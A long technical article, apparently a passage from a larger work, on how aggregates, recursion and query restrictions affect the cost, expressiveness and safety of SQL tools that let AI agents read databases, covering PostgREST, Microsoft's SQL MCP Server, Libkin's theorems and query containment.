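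Missing values can also distort a count. In SQL, `COUNT(*)` counts rows, while `COUNT(observation)` skips rows where that column is null. In an example from PostgREST's *Aggregate Functions*, the first returns 4 and the second returns 2 for the same group.

### How large can the new values get?

MIN and MAX return values already in the column, so they don't affect the d^a limit. COUNT, SUM and AVG can break it. Suppose a table contains the ten numbers 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. A query can form all pairs of different numbers, list the two members of each pair on separate rows, and SUM each pair. This gives 45 different totals, although the d^a limit for one column is 10. The limits for each operator still hold, giving a maximum of 100 + 100 = 200 rows.

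A single sum is never much longer than its inputs. A million salaries of up to six digits have a total of at most 12 digits. Nesting sums makes the numbers grow faster. Suppose a query counts the rows in a 1,000-row table, attaches the count to every row and adds up the copies, then repeats the last two steps with the new total. Each level of nesting multiplies the total by 1,000, adding three digits. If the query can also multiply, it can square the number at each level, which roughly doubles the number of digits.

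| Levels after the first count | Repeated SUM over 1,000 rows | Repeated squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | 10^6 |
| 2 | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| 3 | 10^12 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 10^33 | 10^3072 |

Every result in the table is one row with one column. Libkin shows that if a fixed query uses only whole numbers, addition, multiplication and SUM, and the tables contain no numbers, then the numbers it produces are at most polynomial in the size of the active domain. The exponent depends on the query, so a model that writes long queries can produce enormous numbers. In practice, most number types have a maximum, and a query that exceeds it fails with an overflow error.

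Text grows in the same way. PostgreSQL's STRING_AGG joins the text from all rows into one value, so a million ten-character names become a single value of ten million characters. A cap of 50 rows would not stop that value from filling the model's context. Each application over 1,000 rows multiplies the length by 1,000, so ten characters become 10,000, then ten million, then ten billion. A tool that allows STRING_AGG should limit the number of characters it returns as well as the number of rows.

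With division, a query can also encode a whole table in one fraction, if the database calculates fractions exactly. Libkin assigns a different prime number p to every possible row of a two-column table, then adds up 1/p for each row that is present. If the primes are 2, 3 and 5, a table containing the first and third possible rows gets 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The prime factors of the denominator, 2 and 5, identify the rows in the table. For a table of links in a 20-node network, the denominator can have more than 1,000 digits.

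### Why a row limit no longer limits the work

If a tool adds `LIMIT 50` to a query for open orders, and one order in ten is open, the database can stop after reading about 500 rows. If the query is for the largest order instead, the database has to read every row, because the last one might be the largest. The limit has no effect here because the answer has only one row.

An index on the amount lets the database find the largest order by reading one end of the index. COUNT and SUM generally have no such shortcut, but an index on the customer column lets the database add up one customer's orders without reading anyone else's.

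PostgREST, a program that lets other software query a PostgreSQL database over the web, supports the five standard aggregates but disables them by default. *Configuration*, pgEdge's copy of the PostgREST settings manual, explains that a user might otherwise request the maximum of an unindexed column in a table with millions of rows, which would be slow at best. An attacker could send such requests until the server has no capacity for anyone else.

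Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, explains in *PostgREST Aggregate Functions* that aggregates get special treatment because they can run over a whole table, while pagination can limit other requests to a certain number of rows. Its example is a table of twenty million films with no index on the release year.

This argument is only partly right. Pagination limits the rows a request returns, and several other operations can force a full scan before the database has returned 50 rows, or even one:

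- **Unindexed selection.** A search for an email address that nobody has reads all twenty million rows and returns none.
- **Sorting.** To find the 50 oldest films without an index, the database has to look at the year of every film.
- **Duplicate removal.** If the films come from only 30 countries, a query for the different countries never reaches 50 rows, so it reads to the end of the table.
- **Difference.** The database can't return a row until it knows that the second relation doesn't contain it. Without an index, that means reading the second relation in full.

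PostgREST disables aggregates by default, which blocks one easy way to overload a server. Others remain open because users can still filter and sort, and the row limit, `db-max-rows`, is also off by default. The better argument for disabling aggregates is that ordinary users would cause full scans more often with them. Computing a total over an entire table causes a full scan every time, whereas a request for fifty films rarely does.

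For anyone who enables aggregates, the manual recommends a time limit and an extension that rejects a query if PostgreSQL's estimate of its cost is too high. Both also cover the other kinds of full scan. Supabase's example sets the cost limit at 10,000 units for anonymous users and one million for those who have signed in.

These limits may allow more than they seem to. The default PostgreSQL estimate adds 1 unit for each page of data PostgreSQL reads in order, 0.01 for each row and 0.0025 for each update of a simple aggregate. If the twenty million films take up 100 bytes each, the estimate for finding the latest release year is about half a million units. The limit for anonymous users would stop the query, but a signed-in user could run it. Estimates for scanning one table are usually good, since they depend mostly on the table's size, but estimates for queries with many joins can be far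 too low.

### What it costs to do without aggregates

Suppose a shop has one million orders and a user asks how many there are. If the agent can use COUNT, the database reads the rows, or an index of them, and returns a single row. Otherwise, the agent has to fetch the orders and count them itself.

Without COUNT, counting a million rows at 50 rows per call takes 20,000 calls. With OFFSET, the database produces about ten billion rows in total, because each call produces the skipped rows again. Disabling COUNT to protect the database can therefore multiply its work by 10,000. Continuing from the last key avoids this repetition, but all million rows still have to pass through the model's context or through a program that counts them.

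Partial support for aggregates has a similar effect. PostgREST can add up orders for each customer, but it doesn't support HAVING, the SQL clause that keeps only groups meeting a condition. An agent looking for customers who spent more than 100,000 has to fetch the total for every customer, unless the database's owner has created a view that does this filtering.

A tool can allow aggregates and still control the work by calculating two bounds, one on the rows in the answer and one on the rows that go into each aggregate. The second can be much higher, since a database needs far less computation to add up ten million rows than a model needs to read them. With a declared limit of 50 orders per customer, the number of rows that go into one customer's total has a fixed bound, however large the shop grows.

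### Can aggregates replace recursion?

Counting makes queries more powerful. Libkin gives the example of a query that tests whether one table has more rows than another:

```
SELECT 1 FROM R1
WHERE (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM R1) > (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM R2)
```

No classical query can make this comparison for all tables. SQL with aggregates might therefore also have been able to compute a transitive closure without recursion, which relational algebra can't do.

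Libkin's theorem rules this out for unordered data, meaning values that a query can only compare for equality. The theorem covers queries that use grouping, arithmetic and any aggregate, including functions that no computer can calculate. For any such query on a two-column table, there is a radius r such that if two pairs of values have neighborhoods of radius r with the same structure, the query returns both pairs or neither.

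The proof first translates the query into a logic that has terms for aggregates. It then replaces each aggregate with statements about how many rows have each value. For example, "the total is 10" becomes an infinite list of alternatives, such as one row with 10, or two rows with 5, or one with 4 and one with 6. The third step shows that these statements depend only on neighborhoods. If two pairs have matching neighborhoods of radius 3r + 1, one can match each value in the database with its own partner so that the first pair plus the value and the second pair plus the partner have matching neighborhoods of radius r. Any condition that depends only on those neighborhoods then holds for equally many values in both cases, so anything calculated from these counts is also the same.

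Each level of nested counting over nodes increases the radius from r to 3r + 1. The radius is 0 for a query with no nesting, and 1, 4 and 13 for queries with one, two and three levels. It is fixed for any given query, so the earlier argument about two people in a long chain of managers also applies here.

The same theorem shows that an agent without recursion can't test whether a management table contains a cycle, which would be a useful check before running a recursive query. *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) applies the theorem to databases with missing values and shows that, for some simple queries, no SQL query with grouping and aggregates can determine whether the answer is the same however those values are filled in.

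But most real data is ordered. The ids in Manages are integers, and SQL can compare them with "<" and add them up. The theorem doesn't apply to queries that do this, and nobody knows whether they can compute a closure.

Libkin links this question to TC⁰, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. SQL with ordering, whole numbers and SUM can express everything in uniform TC⁰, the version in which a simple procedure describes the circuits. Every yes-or-no question it can express falls within a slightly larger version of TC⁰. Following a chain, as closure requires, is one of the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. A proof that this form of SQL can't express closure would therefore show that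 uniform TC⁰ is smaller than NL.

Ordering adds some power, even for questions whose answers don't depend on the order. If a table links n elements in a chain and marks the first log₂ n of them (19 for a million elements), a query with ordering can compute the transitive closure of the marked part. The theorem rules this out for queries without ordering.

The general question was still open in late 2026. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) assumes that NL is larger than L, its deterministic counterpart, to show that following directed links is outside uniform TC⁰. According to *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), researchers believe that each class in the sequence from TC⁰ through logarithmic memory to the harder counting problems is smaller than the next, but haven't proved this for any of them. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) also lists general lower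 bounds for TC⁰ circuits as an open problem.

In November 2026, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this doesn't give a way to separate the traditional complexity classes, so it doesn't settle the question about SQL.

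With exact fractions and no limit on the available functions, a query can pack a table into one fraction, and a suitable function can then work out anything computable from it, including a closure. Libkin considers this only of theoretical interest because the numbers get so large. In practice, an agent that has to follow chains of unknown length needs recursion or a closure operator.

### Aggregates inside recursion

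Suppose a table lists direct flights and their prices:

| from | to | price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 12 |

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest route from city 1 to every city. A recursive query that adds up prices starts with the (city, total price) rows (2, 5) and (3, 12), then produces (1, 10) and (3, 9), then (2, 15) and (3, 22), and so on. Every round produces new rows because flying back and forth between cities 1 and 2 keeps raising the total. Taking the minimum afterwards doesn't help because the recursion never ends.

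The query does end if each round keeps only the lowest price for each city:

| Round | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 5 | 12 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The second round changes nothing, so the query stops. The price for city 1 is the cheapest round trip. When no price is negative, a detour around a cycle can't make a trip cheaper, so some cheapest route has no such detours. With d cities, such a route has at most d flights, so the query finishes after about d rounds. The answer has at most one row per city, but its prices are new values, so the rule against new values would also reject this harmless query.

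This argument fails if prices can be negative. If the flight from 2 to 1 came with a refund of 6, each round trip would cost −1. The lowest price for city 2 would fall from 5 to 4, then 3, and keep falling forever.

*Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* (Abo Khamis, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) gives a general test for when such recursion ends. Its language, Datalog°, replaces Datalog's "or" and "and" with two other operations, one that combines alternative routes and one that extends a route by a step. For cheapest flights, these are minimum and addition. Suppose a route may go around a loop zero times, once, twice and so on. The operations are stable if, whatever the loop's value, the combined value of these alternatives stops changing after some number of laps. Every Datalog° program ends if the operations are stable, and some program runs forever if they aren't.

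| What the recursion keeps | Combine routes with | Extend a route with | Effect of more laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| whether a route exists | or | and | none |
| the lowest price, with no negative prices | minimum | addition | none |
| the k lowest prices, with no negative prices | keeping the k lowest | addition | none after k − 1 laps |
| the lowest price, with negative prices | minimum | addition | can lower the price forever |
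| the number of routes | addition | multiplication | can raise the number forever |

The first row is ordinary Datalog. The last row describes relations that keep duplicates, with a count of copies for each tuple, so it also explains why a UNION ALL query runs forever on a cycle.

If going around a cycle even once never changes the result, a program needs at most N rounds, where N is the number of rows it could possibly derive. If repeated trips can change the result, the guarantee is much weaker. For a query that keeps the two lowest prices, with N = 10, the general bound is 88,572 rounds, or 2,046 if each rule reads a recursive relation at most once. These are upper limits, and *On the Convergence Rate of Linear Datalogo over Stable Semirings* (2023) notes that the exact maximum was unknown even for this simpler kind of program.

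A recursive sum over a cycle can run forever even when its total approaches a limit. Suppose two companies each own half of the other. In a recursive calculation of indirect ownership, each full trip around the cycle adds a quarter of the previous amount, giving 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 and so on. The total approaches 4/3 but never reaches it, so with exact fractions the recursion doesn't end. With rounded arithmetic, it stops once the additions become too small to change the total.

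If the data has no cycles, sums inside recursion are safe and can save a lot of work. On the chain of 30 diamonds, a recursive query that sums route counts needs only one number per node and gets the total of 2^30 routes at the bottom node after about 60 rounds, while the UNION ALL query returns a separate row for each route.

Abo Khamis and colleagues report that neither the SQL standard of 1999 nor Soufflé, a popular open-source Datalog system, allows aggregates inside recursion. Aggregates are difficult to allow there because they can invalidate earlier results. When the price for city 3 falls from 12 to 9, the row (3, 12) must be removed, and recursion that removes rows may never finish. The older solution is to apply the aggregate only after the recursion is complete, which is safe but useless for flights that form a cycle.

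*Fixpoint Semantics and Optimization of Recursive Datalog Programs with Aggregates* (2017) shows how to move the minimum from the later layer into the recursive rules, on the condition that every distance is at least zero. Datalog° can also use a version of semi-naive evaluation in which each round extends only the routes to cities whose price has just fallen. According to Abo Khamis and colleagues, Datalog systems and SQL databases had not adopted the many earlier proposals for combining recursion with aggregates.

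In standard SQL, an agent can still find the cheapest route by listing every route that doesn't repeat a city and then taking the minimum price. There can be an enormous number of these routes, as with the CYCLE clause, whereas taking the minimum inside the recursion would keep only one price per city. A tool could instead offer cheapest routes as a built-in operator, as with transitive closure, and reject any table that contains a negative price.

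## How can a tool accept classical queries and nothing more?

A classical query has no side effects. It is a mathematical function that takes tables as input and returns a table, so the same input always gives the same output. An SQL SELECT, however, can call functions written in a programming language, and those can do almost anything. A tool that only checks whether a statement begins with SELECT therefore guarantees very little.

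### What a SELECT can do besides read

Suppose a shop's developers have installed a function called `cancel_order`, which marks an order as cancelled and returns its number. This query cancels every order of customer 7:

```
SELECT cancel_order(id) FROM Orders WHERE customer = 7
```

Moving the function into the condition is worse, because SQL doesn't specify which half of `WHERE customer = 7 AND cancel_order(id) > 0` the database tests first. If it tests the customer first, it cancels only that customer's orders, but if it calls the function first, it cancels everyone's. An optimizer can rearrange a classical query freely because running the query does nothing except compute the answer.

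PostgreSQL labels every function volatile, stable or immutable, as *Function Volatility Categories* in its manual explains. A volatile function, the default, may modify the database and may return something different on every call. Stable and immutable functions may not modify the database. PostgreSQL enforces this for functions written in SQL and its standard procedural languages by allowing them no SQL command except SELECT, but a stable function can still call a volatile one. The labels also don't show whether a function ever finishes. A tool that allows some functions therefore needs a list of specific functions that a person has reviewed.

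Several built-in functions also do more than calculate. In PostgreSQL, `pg_sleep` waits for a given number of seconds while occupying a connection. Crunchy Data's *System Administration Functions*, a copy of part of the manual, lists `set_config`, which changes a configuration setting. Other functions read files on the server, though by default only superusers, PostgreSQL's most powerful accounts, can call them. Some SELECT clauses also have side effects. `INTO` creates a table from the result, and `FOR UPDATE` locks the rows so that others temporarily can't change them.

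A read-only transaction blocks many of these effects. It forbids commands that create, alter or drop anything, and it forbids writes to ordinary tables, even from inside a function. But it doesn't stop a function from waiting or looping, and PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* describes it as a high-level notion of read-only that doesn't prevent all writes to disk.

### What a pure query still affects

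Even a query with no function calls uses processor time, memory and disk bandwidth that other users need. A sort too large for memory goes into temporary files. The query also pushes other data out of the database's cache, so the next user's query may be slower.

Even a plain SELECT takes a lock on the table. In PostgreSQL, this is the weakest kind and conflicts only with the strongest, which commands such as DROP TABLE need. Ordinary updates can continue while the SELECT runs. But if an agent's query runs for an hour and an administrator tries to drop a column, that command has to wait, and every later query on the table waits behind it.

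A SELECT can even change a table's stored pages. In the mailing-list exchange *EXPLAIN BUFFERS*, Garnashevich and Lane discuss why PostgreSQL reported changed pages after a read. The cause is hint bits, which record whether the transaction that wrote a row has committed. The rows themselves stay the same, so the third promise still holds.

Logs and timing matter more for privacy. A server that logs queries also stores their constants, such as a patient's name in a condition. A query's running time can reveal something about rows it doesn't return, because a join that matches a million rows and then discards them all takes longer than one that matches none.

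### Four ways to enforce the restriction

| Design | What the agent sends | What the database runs | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | SQL text | the same text | a list of everything dangerous |
| Parser with an allowlist | SQL text | the same text | the list of allowed constructs, and a parser that reads SQL exactly as the database does |
| Operator tree | a tree of operators | SQL that the tool writes | the translation of each operator |
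| Fixed queries | the name of a query, and values | SQL that a developer wrote earlier | every query on the list |

**Forbidden words.** The simplest tool rejects any text that contains words such as DELETE or DROP. This blocks harmless queries, such as a search for orders whose status is "delete requested", and lets through `cancel_order`, which contains no forbidden word. The list would need updating whenever the database gained a feature or a developer installed a function. Checks on SQL text have repeatedly failed in practice. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) and *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), both published in September, describe failures of the same read-only check in Amazon's PostgreSQL tool for agents.

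Besides an update that fixes both faults, AWS recommends a safeguard that doesn't depend on the check, which is to connect the tool through its own database role with only the privileges it needs. A read-only agent needs permission to connect, to use the relevant schemas (named groups of tables) and to read their tables, and the role should force read-only transactions. The tool should never connect as a superuser, because superusers bypass the rules that hide individual rows, can read stored credentials and can end other people's sessions. With these limits, the database rejects a forbidden write even if the tool lets the statement through.

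The read-only transactions are useful even though the role's privileges are limited. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role call a newly created function, and a function can run with its owner's privileges. A role that can only read tables might therefore still be able to call `cancel_order`, but the read-only transaction would make the attempt fail. The role's settings protect only the third promise, however, because a role with minimal privileges can still send an endless recursion or a product of five large tables.

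A safer tool parses the query into a syntax tree and rejects it if the tree contains anything not on an allowlist. MCPg, a PostgreSQL server for agents, checks user-supplied SQL this way. For classical queries, the list would contain SELECT DISTINCT with plain column names, FROM, joins on equal columns, WHERE with comparisons, AND, OR and NOT, column renaming, UNION and EXCEPT. The tool would reject function calls, WITH RECURSIVE and any feature that a future version of SQL adds, because they are not on the list.

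Checking the query text is a weak point because the database parses the text again before running it. If the two parsers interpret a statement differently, the tool has checked a different query from the one that runs. Names can also hide function calls. `Person` may be a view, a stored query that users can treat as a table, and that query may call functions. In PostgreSQL, developers can define their own operators, so even `=` can stand for a custom function. The tool therefore has to look up what each name refers to.

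**Operator tree.** The agent sends a nested structure instead of SQL. Each node is one of the six operators, a table or a constant relation, and the tool writes the SQL from it. The format cannot express a function call or a DELETE, so no one has to maintain a blocklist. The tool must still know whether each table is a base table or a view, because a view can hide a function call here too.

Models have seen far more SQL than any tree format, but Pinheiro's tests with Datalog suggest that this handicap is small for a capable model. A tool can also avoid the problem by accepting the allowed subset of SQL, parsing it into an operator tree and generating new SQL from the tree. The database never receives the agent's text, so a difference between the tool's parser and the database's can't let a forbidden construct through.

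**Fixed queries.** A developer can write all the queries in advance and let the agent choose one and fill in values. Microsoft's *What's new in Data API builder version 2.0 (March 2026)* (2026) gives the example of a stored procedure (a program kept in the database) that the agent sees as a tool called GetBookById. Each query can use recursion or aggregates, because its author can test it and set suitable limits. But the agent can only run queries that the developer anticipated. Reviewers must also read every procedure, since one with a harmless name may write to tables.

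### A small grammar, and one request

The format for an operator tree can be very short. In this sketch, a vertical bar means "or":

```
query     ::= table NAME
            | constant { COLUMN: VALUE, ... }
            | project [COLUMN, ...] of query
            | select condition of query
            | rename COLUMN to COLUMN of query
            | join query with query
            | union query with query
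            | difference query minus query
condition ::= COLUMN comparison COLUMN
            | COLUMN comparison VALUE
            | condition and condition
            | condition or condition
            | not condition
comparison ::= = | <> | < | <= | > | >=
```

A real tool would use a structured data format such as JSON, in which the nesting is explicit. Suppose a user wants the names of people in Bergen who manage somebody. With brackets to show the nesting, the agent sends:

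```
project [name] of (
  join (select city = 'Bergen' of (table Person))
  with (rename boss to id of (project [boss] of (table Manages))))
```

The tool first matches the request against the grammar. A node such as `call cancel_order` fits no rule, so the tool would reject it before writing any SQL. It then works from the tables upwards and calculates two things for each node, the columns with their types and the maximum number of rows:

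| Node | Columns | Most rows |
|---|---|---|
| table Person | id (number), name (text), city (text) | 5 |
| select city = 'Bergen' | the same | 5 |
| table Manages | boss (number), worker (number) | 4 |
| project [boss] | boss (number) | 4 |
| rename boss to id | id (number) | 4 |
| join | id (number), name (text), city (text) | 4 |
| project [name] | name (text) | 4 |

The type check passes because city and 'Bergen' are both text, and because the two inputs of the join share a column, id, with the same type. If the agent had compared city with the number 7, the tool's error message could have named the column. If the agent had forgotten the rename, the join would have been a Cartesian product, and a well-designed tool would prompt the agent to confirm it.

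The join has at most four rows because id is the key of Person. The tool compares this bound with its threshold and accepts the query. Because the grammar has no named subqueries, every reference to a table must be written out in the request, so a cap on request length also caps the exponent in the n^k bound.

Finally the tool writes the SQL, using a template for each operator:

```
SELECT DISTINCT p.name
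FROM (SELECT id, name, city FROM Person WHERE city = $1) AS p
JOIN (SELECT DISTINCT boss AS id FROM Manages) AS m ON m.id = p.id
```

The tool sends the value "Bergen" separately, as the parameter `$1`, so the database treats it as data whatever characters it contains. The tool copies table and column names from its own catalogue instead of from the request. The query returns Cem.

The guarantee now depends on the templates. Each must remove duplicates where they can arise, which is why DISTINCT appears twice. Person needs no DISTINCT because its key already makes each row unique. The developer must also decide how to handle nulls, since EXCEPT treats two nulls as the same value while `=` does not. The simplest solution is to offer only columns that can't contain nulls. There are few templates, so a developer can test them thoroughly or prove them correct, which nobody can do for every SQL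 query a model might write.

### Microsoft's SQL MCP Server

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server is a widely available tool of the operator-tree kind, although its trees are very small. It is part of Data API builder, an open-source program that gives other software controlled access to a database. By design, the server does not accept SQL written by a model. An agent fills in the fields of a request, and the server builds the query from them.

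Microsoft's *Considering NL2SQL?* (2026) gives reasons for caution about letting a model write SQL. A model may write a different query each time it gets the same question, so nobody can test all its queries beforehand. A resource-intensive query can slow down a database that many applications share. Asking users to approve each query assumes that they know both SQL and the data, and people who are overwhelmed will approve mistakes. Wrong answers worry Microsoft more than a dropped table, because people notice a missing table. The company still recommends model-written SQL for developers working on a new database and for open-ended exploration.

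In an example from the same post, the agent looks up actors in *Star Trek: Voyager*. It specifies the entity SeriesActors, the columns Actor and Series, a filter, a sort order and a maximum of five rows. An entity is a table, view or procedure that the operator has chosen to expose. The server turns the request into a SELECT with the series title as a parameter, and the same request always produces the same SQL.

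This consistency covers only the server's translation of the request, which the model still writes. Microsoft's *What questions will you ask your data agent?* (2026) includes a sample question asking for the best customer of the past 12 months, but the sample request filters for orders since 1 January 2025. The post appeared on 2 March 2026, so the filter covers 14 months. Each time, the server would translate this request correctly but might return the wrong customer.

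According to Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server*, the server has seven tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| describe_entities | lists what the agent's role may use |
| read_records | reads rows from one table or view |
| aggregate_records | counts, sums, averages, or finds a minimum or maximum |
| create_record | adds a row |
| update_record | changes a row |
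| delete_record | removes a row |
| execute_entity | runs a stored procedure |

The tool read_records offers selection, projection, sorting and paging, but it can't join. Microsoft says this improves performance and limits how much of the model's context a result takes up, and it suggests views or stored procedures for anything more complex. To find the managers in Bergen, an agent would read the bosses from Manages, then read the rows from Person with city Bergen and id 1 or 3. With a hundred thousand managers that would be impractical, and the agent would need a view that somebody had already prepared.

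Without joins, an answer can't have more rows than the table or view it comes from. A view may still contain a join that is slow to compute. The server also caches the results of read_records, so an agent may get a slightly outdated answer.

An earlier version of the same page lists only six tools. Microsoft added the seventh, aggregate_records, in 2026. It also works on one table or view at a time, but it can group rows and, unlike PostgREST, keep only groups that meet a condition. PostgREST disables aggregates by default, while Microsoft enables them and provides a timeout of 1 to 600 seconds. The switch for read_records has no such timeout, although an unindexed filter or sort can force just as large a scan.

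The four remaining tools can write. Updates and deletions require the row's primary key, so a single call can't change a whole table because the model forgot a condition, as in the bookings scenario. A stored procedure has no such limit. Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) shows that all seven tools are on by default, and its quick-start example gives anonymous users every permission on the Customers table. For read-only use, an operator has to change the settings:

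```
"dml-tools": {
  "describe-entities": true,
  "read-records": true,
  "aggregate-records": { "enabled": true, "query-timeout": 30 },
  "create-record": false,
  "update-record": false,
  "delete-record": false,
  "execute-entity": false
}
```

A disabled tool disappears from the list the agent sees. The operator should also give the agent's role read-only permission and check any stored procedure offered as a separate tool. The server connects to the database through an ordinary account, so AWS's advice about privileges applies too.

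The choice of tables needs the same attention. Since version 2.0 (June 2026), the server's ready-made container image has included a basic configuration. *My Favorite Undocumented Feature in SQL MCP Server* (Nixon, 2026) explains that this configuration exposes every table in every schema as soon as someone supplies a connection string. This is convenient for a demonstration but a poor choice for a company's real data. The October release, described in *Data API builder 2.1.5* (Robles, 2026), tightened authorization and added a list of allowed hosts and origins. These changes help control who can reach the server, but they don't narrow what a permitted agent may ask.

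No deployed tool appears to offer exactly the six operators, though a company may have built one privately. SQL MCP Server lacks join, union and difference but adds aggregates and write operations. Pinheiro's experimental Datalog tool has joins and recursion but no difference. A tool restricted to classical queries could therefore be built from existing parts, but there is no record of use to judge the design by.

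### What a tool can check before running a query

A tool can very quickly check that a request fits the grammar, that its types match and that its bound is low enough. Some access policies also require comparing two queries, which is much harder. One query is contained in another if, on every possible database, each row it returns is also in the other's answer. Two queries are equivalent if each is contained in the other.

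Suppose a policy allows an agent to see the names of people in Oslo, and the agent asks for the names of people in Oslo who manage somebody. For queries built only from selection with equality conditions, projection and join (renaming makes no difference), an algorithm can decide containment. Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin published the method in 1977:

1. Build the smallest database on which the agent's query returns a row, with a placeholder for each unknown value. Here Person contains (x, n, Oslo) and Manages contains (x, w), and the query returns n.
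2. Run the policy's query on this database. It finds (x, n, Oslo) and also returns n.
3. Since the placeholder answer appears in both results, the agent's query is contained in the policy's.

This one test covers every database. If the agent's query returns Ada on real data, the data must contain rows such as (1, Ada, Oslo) and (1, 2). Replacing x, n and w with 1, Ada and 2 turns the small database into these rows, so the policy's query returns Ada from them just as it returned n in the test. The other rows in the real database don't change this, because adding rows never removes an answer from a query built with these operators.

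The test correctly fails in the other direction. The smallest database for the policy's query has the row (x, n, Oslo) and an empty Manages table, and the agent's query returns nothing on that database.

Deciding containment is NP-complete, so no fast method is known for very long queries. But the test database needs only one row for each table the query mentions, so a query that joins ten tables needs ten rows. Containment remains decidable if the queries can also use union.

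The method fails for queries that use difference, because adding a row to the database can remove a row from the answer. No algorithm can decide containment for queries that may use all six operators. Q − Q is always empty, so a query Q is contained in it exactly when Q never returns a row. An algorithm for containment could therefore decide whether any query can ever return a row, which is undecidable for relational algebra. The same argument rules out an algorithm for equivalence.

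A tool could instead run the agent's query and the policy's query on the current tables, and refuse the request if the agent's query returns any rows that the policy's does not. This check always finishes, but the agent can infer from a refusal that such rows exist.

Containment is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. The agent's query returns only permitted names, but it reveals which of those people are managers, even though Manages doesn't appear in the policy. A better rule would allow a query only if its answer can be computed from permitted data alone.

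An operator tree makes this rule easy to enforce, because the tool controls which names may follow the word `table`. The tool's operator can define a view with the names of people in Oslo and leave Person and Manages out of the catalogue. Any query the agent builds then depends only on permitted data, even if it uses difference, so the tool never has to compare two queries.

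## Which questions can the agent no longer answer in one query?

An agent limited to the six operators can't get a total, an average or a count from one query, and it can't follow a chain of unknown length. It can still find the largest order, the customers with at least three orders and the customers who bought every product, but these queries can take far more work than their usual SQL versions.

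### What the six operators can still express

Suppose a table called Orders has the columns id, customer and amount. An amount is the largest if no other amount exceeds it. The agent can therefore collect every amount that is smaller than some other amount and subtract these from the full list. With A standing for `π[amount](Orders)`, the query is:

`A − π[amount](σ[amount < other](A ⋈ ρ[amount→other](A)))`

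In SQL it looks like this:

```
SELECT amount FROM Orders
EXCEPT
SELECT a.amount FROM Orders AS a JOIN Orders AS b ON a.amount < b.amount
```

If the amounts are 10, 25 and 40, the join finds the pairs (10, 25), (10, 40) and (25, 40). The smaller amounts are 10 and 25, so the difference leaves 40. Joining this result with Orders gives the order with the largest amount, or all such orders if there is a tie.

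With n different amounts, n(n − 1)/2 pairs meet the condition. A million amounts give about half a trillion pairs, which would take almost six days at a million pairs per second. MAX reads the million rows once. A tool that writes its own SQL could detect this pattern and send MAX to the database instead. If the column has no nulls, the two queries differ only on an empty table, where MAX returns a null and the classical query returns no rows.

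The agent can find the ten largest amounts by repeating the join. The first join finds every amount except the largest. The second finds every amount smaller than at least one of those, which excludes the two largest, and so on. After ten joins, only the amounts outside the top ten remain, and the agent subtracts them from the full list. With 1,000 different amounts, the ten joins form about 4.95 million pairs in total.

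To find customers with at least three orders, the agent joins three copies of Orders:

```
SELECT DISTINCT a.customer
FROM Orders AS a
JOIN Orders AS b ON b.customer = a.customer AND a.id < b.id
JOIN Orders AS c ON c.customer = b.customer AND b.id < c.id
```

The condition "<" ensures that the three orders are different and that each group of three appears only once. A customer with 50 orders still produces 19,600 groups, which yield only one row in the answer.

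Database theorists use the name "division" for queries such as "which customers bought every product?" Suppose Ada bought a pen and ink, Bo bought only a pen, and the shop sells nothing else. The agent's query works in four steps:

1. Pair every customer with every product, which gives four pairs.
2. Subtract the actual purchases. Only (Bo, ink) remains.
3. Project onto the customer. Bo is missing at least one product.
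4. Subtract Bo from the list of customers, which leaves Ada.

With 10,000 customers and 2,000 products, the first step forms 20 million pairs. Badia, Kolaitis and Noguera (2025), in *Codd's Theorem for Databases over Semirings*, credit Codd with showing that the basic operators can express division. They prove that these operators cannot express it when relations keep duplicates, so the agent needs set semantics for division.

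### What is lost

If two invoices are for 30 and 45, their total is 75. A classical query can return only values from the active domain, so it cannot return 75 if that number does not occur in the database. The same limit rules out averages.

A classical query can return each customer's number of orders only if that number has a fixed maximum. It can test for any particular number. For example, customers with exactly three orders are those with at least three, minus those with at least four. If the shop allows at most 50 orders per customer, a union of 50 such queries, each joined with a constant relation that contains its number, returns every customer's count. Without a fixed maximum, no query is long enough to cover every possible count.

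The agent also can't determine in one query whether a table has an even number of rows (parity). Suppose Spoiler and Duplicator play their game on two single-column tables, one with ten values and the other with eleven, and queries can compare values only for equality. Whenever Spoiler picks a new value from one table, Duplicator picks any new value from the other. If Spoiler repeats a value, Duplicator repeats its partner. Neither table runs out within ten rounds, so every formula of depth 10 gives the same answer on both tables, although only one has an even number of rows. The same argument with larger tables rules out deeper formulas. Parity remains inexpressible if queries can also use "<", though the proof is harder.

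Chains of unknown length are the remaining loss, since no classical query computes the transitive closure of every table.

### How often people need the missing features

Text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test how well models translate questions into queries, pair each question with a correct SQL query. *OmniSQL* (2025) counts the SQL features in several of them:

| Benchmark | Questions | Queries with an aggregate | Queries with a WITH clause |
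|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 80,654 | 28% | 0 |
| Spider | 10,181 | 37% | 0 |
| BIRD | 12,751 | at least 40% | at least 9 |
| ScienceBenchmark | 5,031 | 25% | 0 |
| EHRSQL (health records) | 20,108 | 58% | 0 |

The figures for BIRD are minimums because its test questions are secret. Recursive queries need a WITH clause, so these benchmarks contain almost no recursion. That doesn't show that people rarely need recursion, since recursive queries over hierarchies, such as product categories and company departments, are common in practice, according to *Translating Relational Queries into Spreadsheets* (2013).

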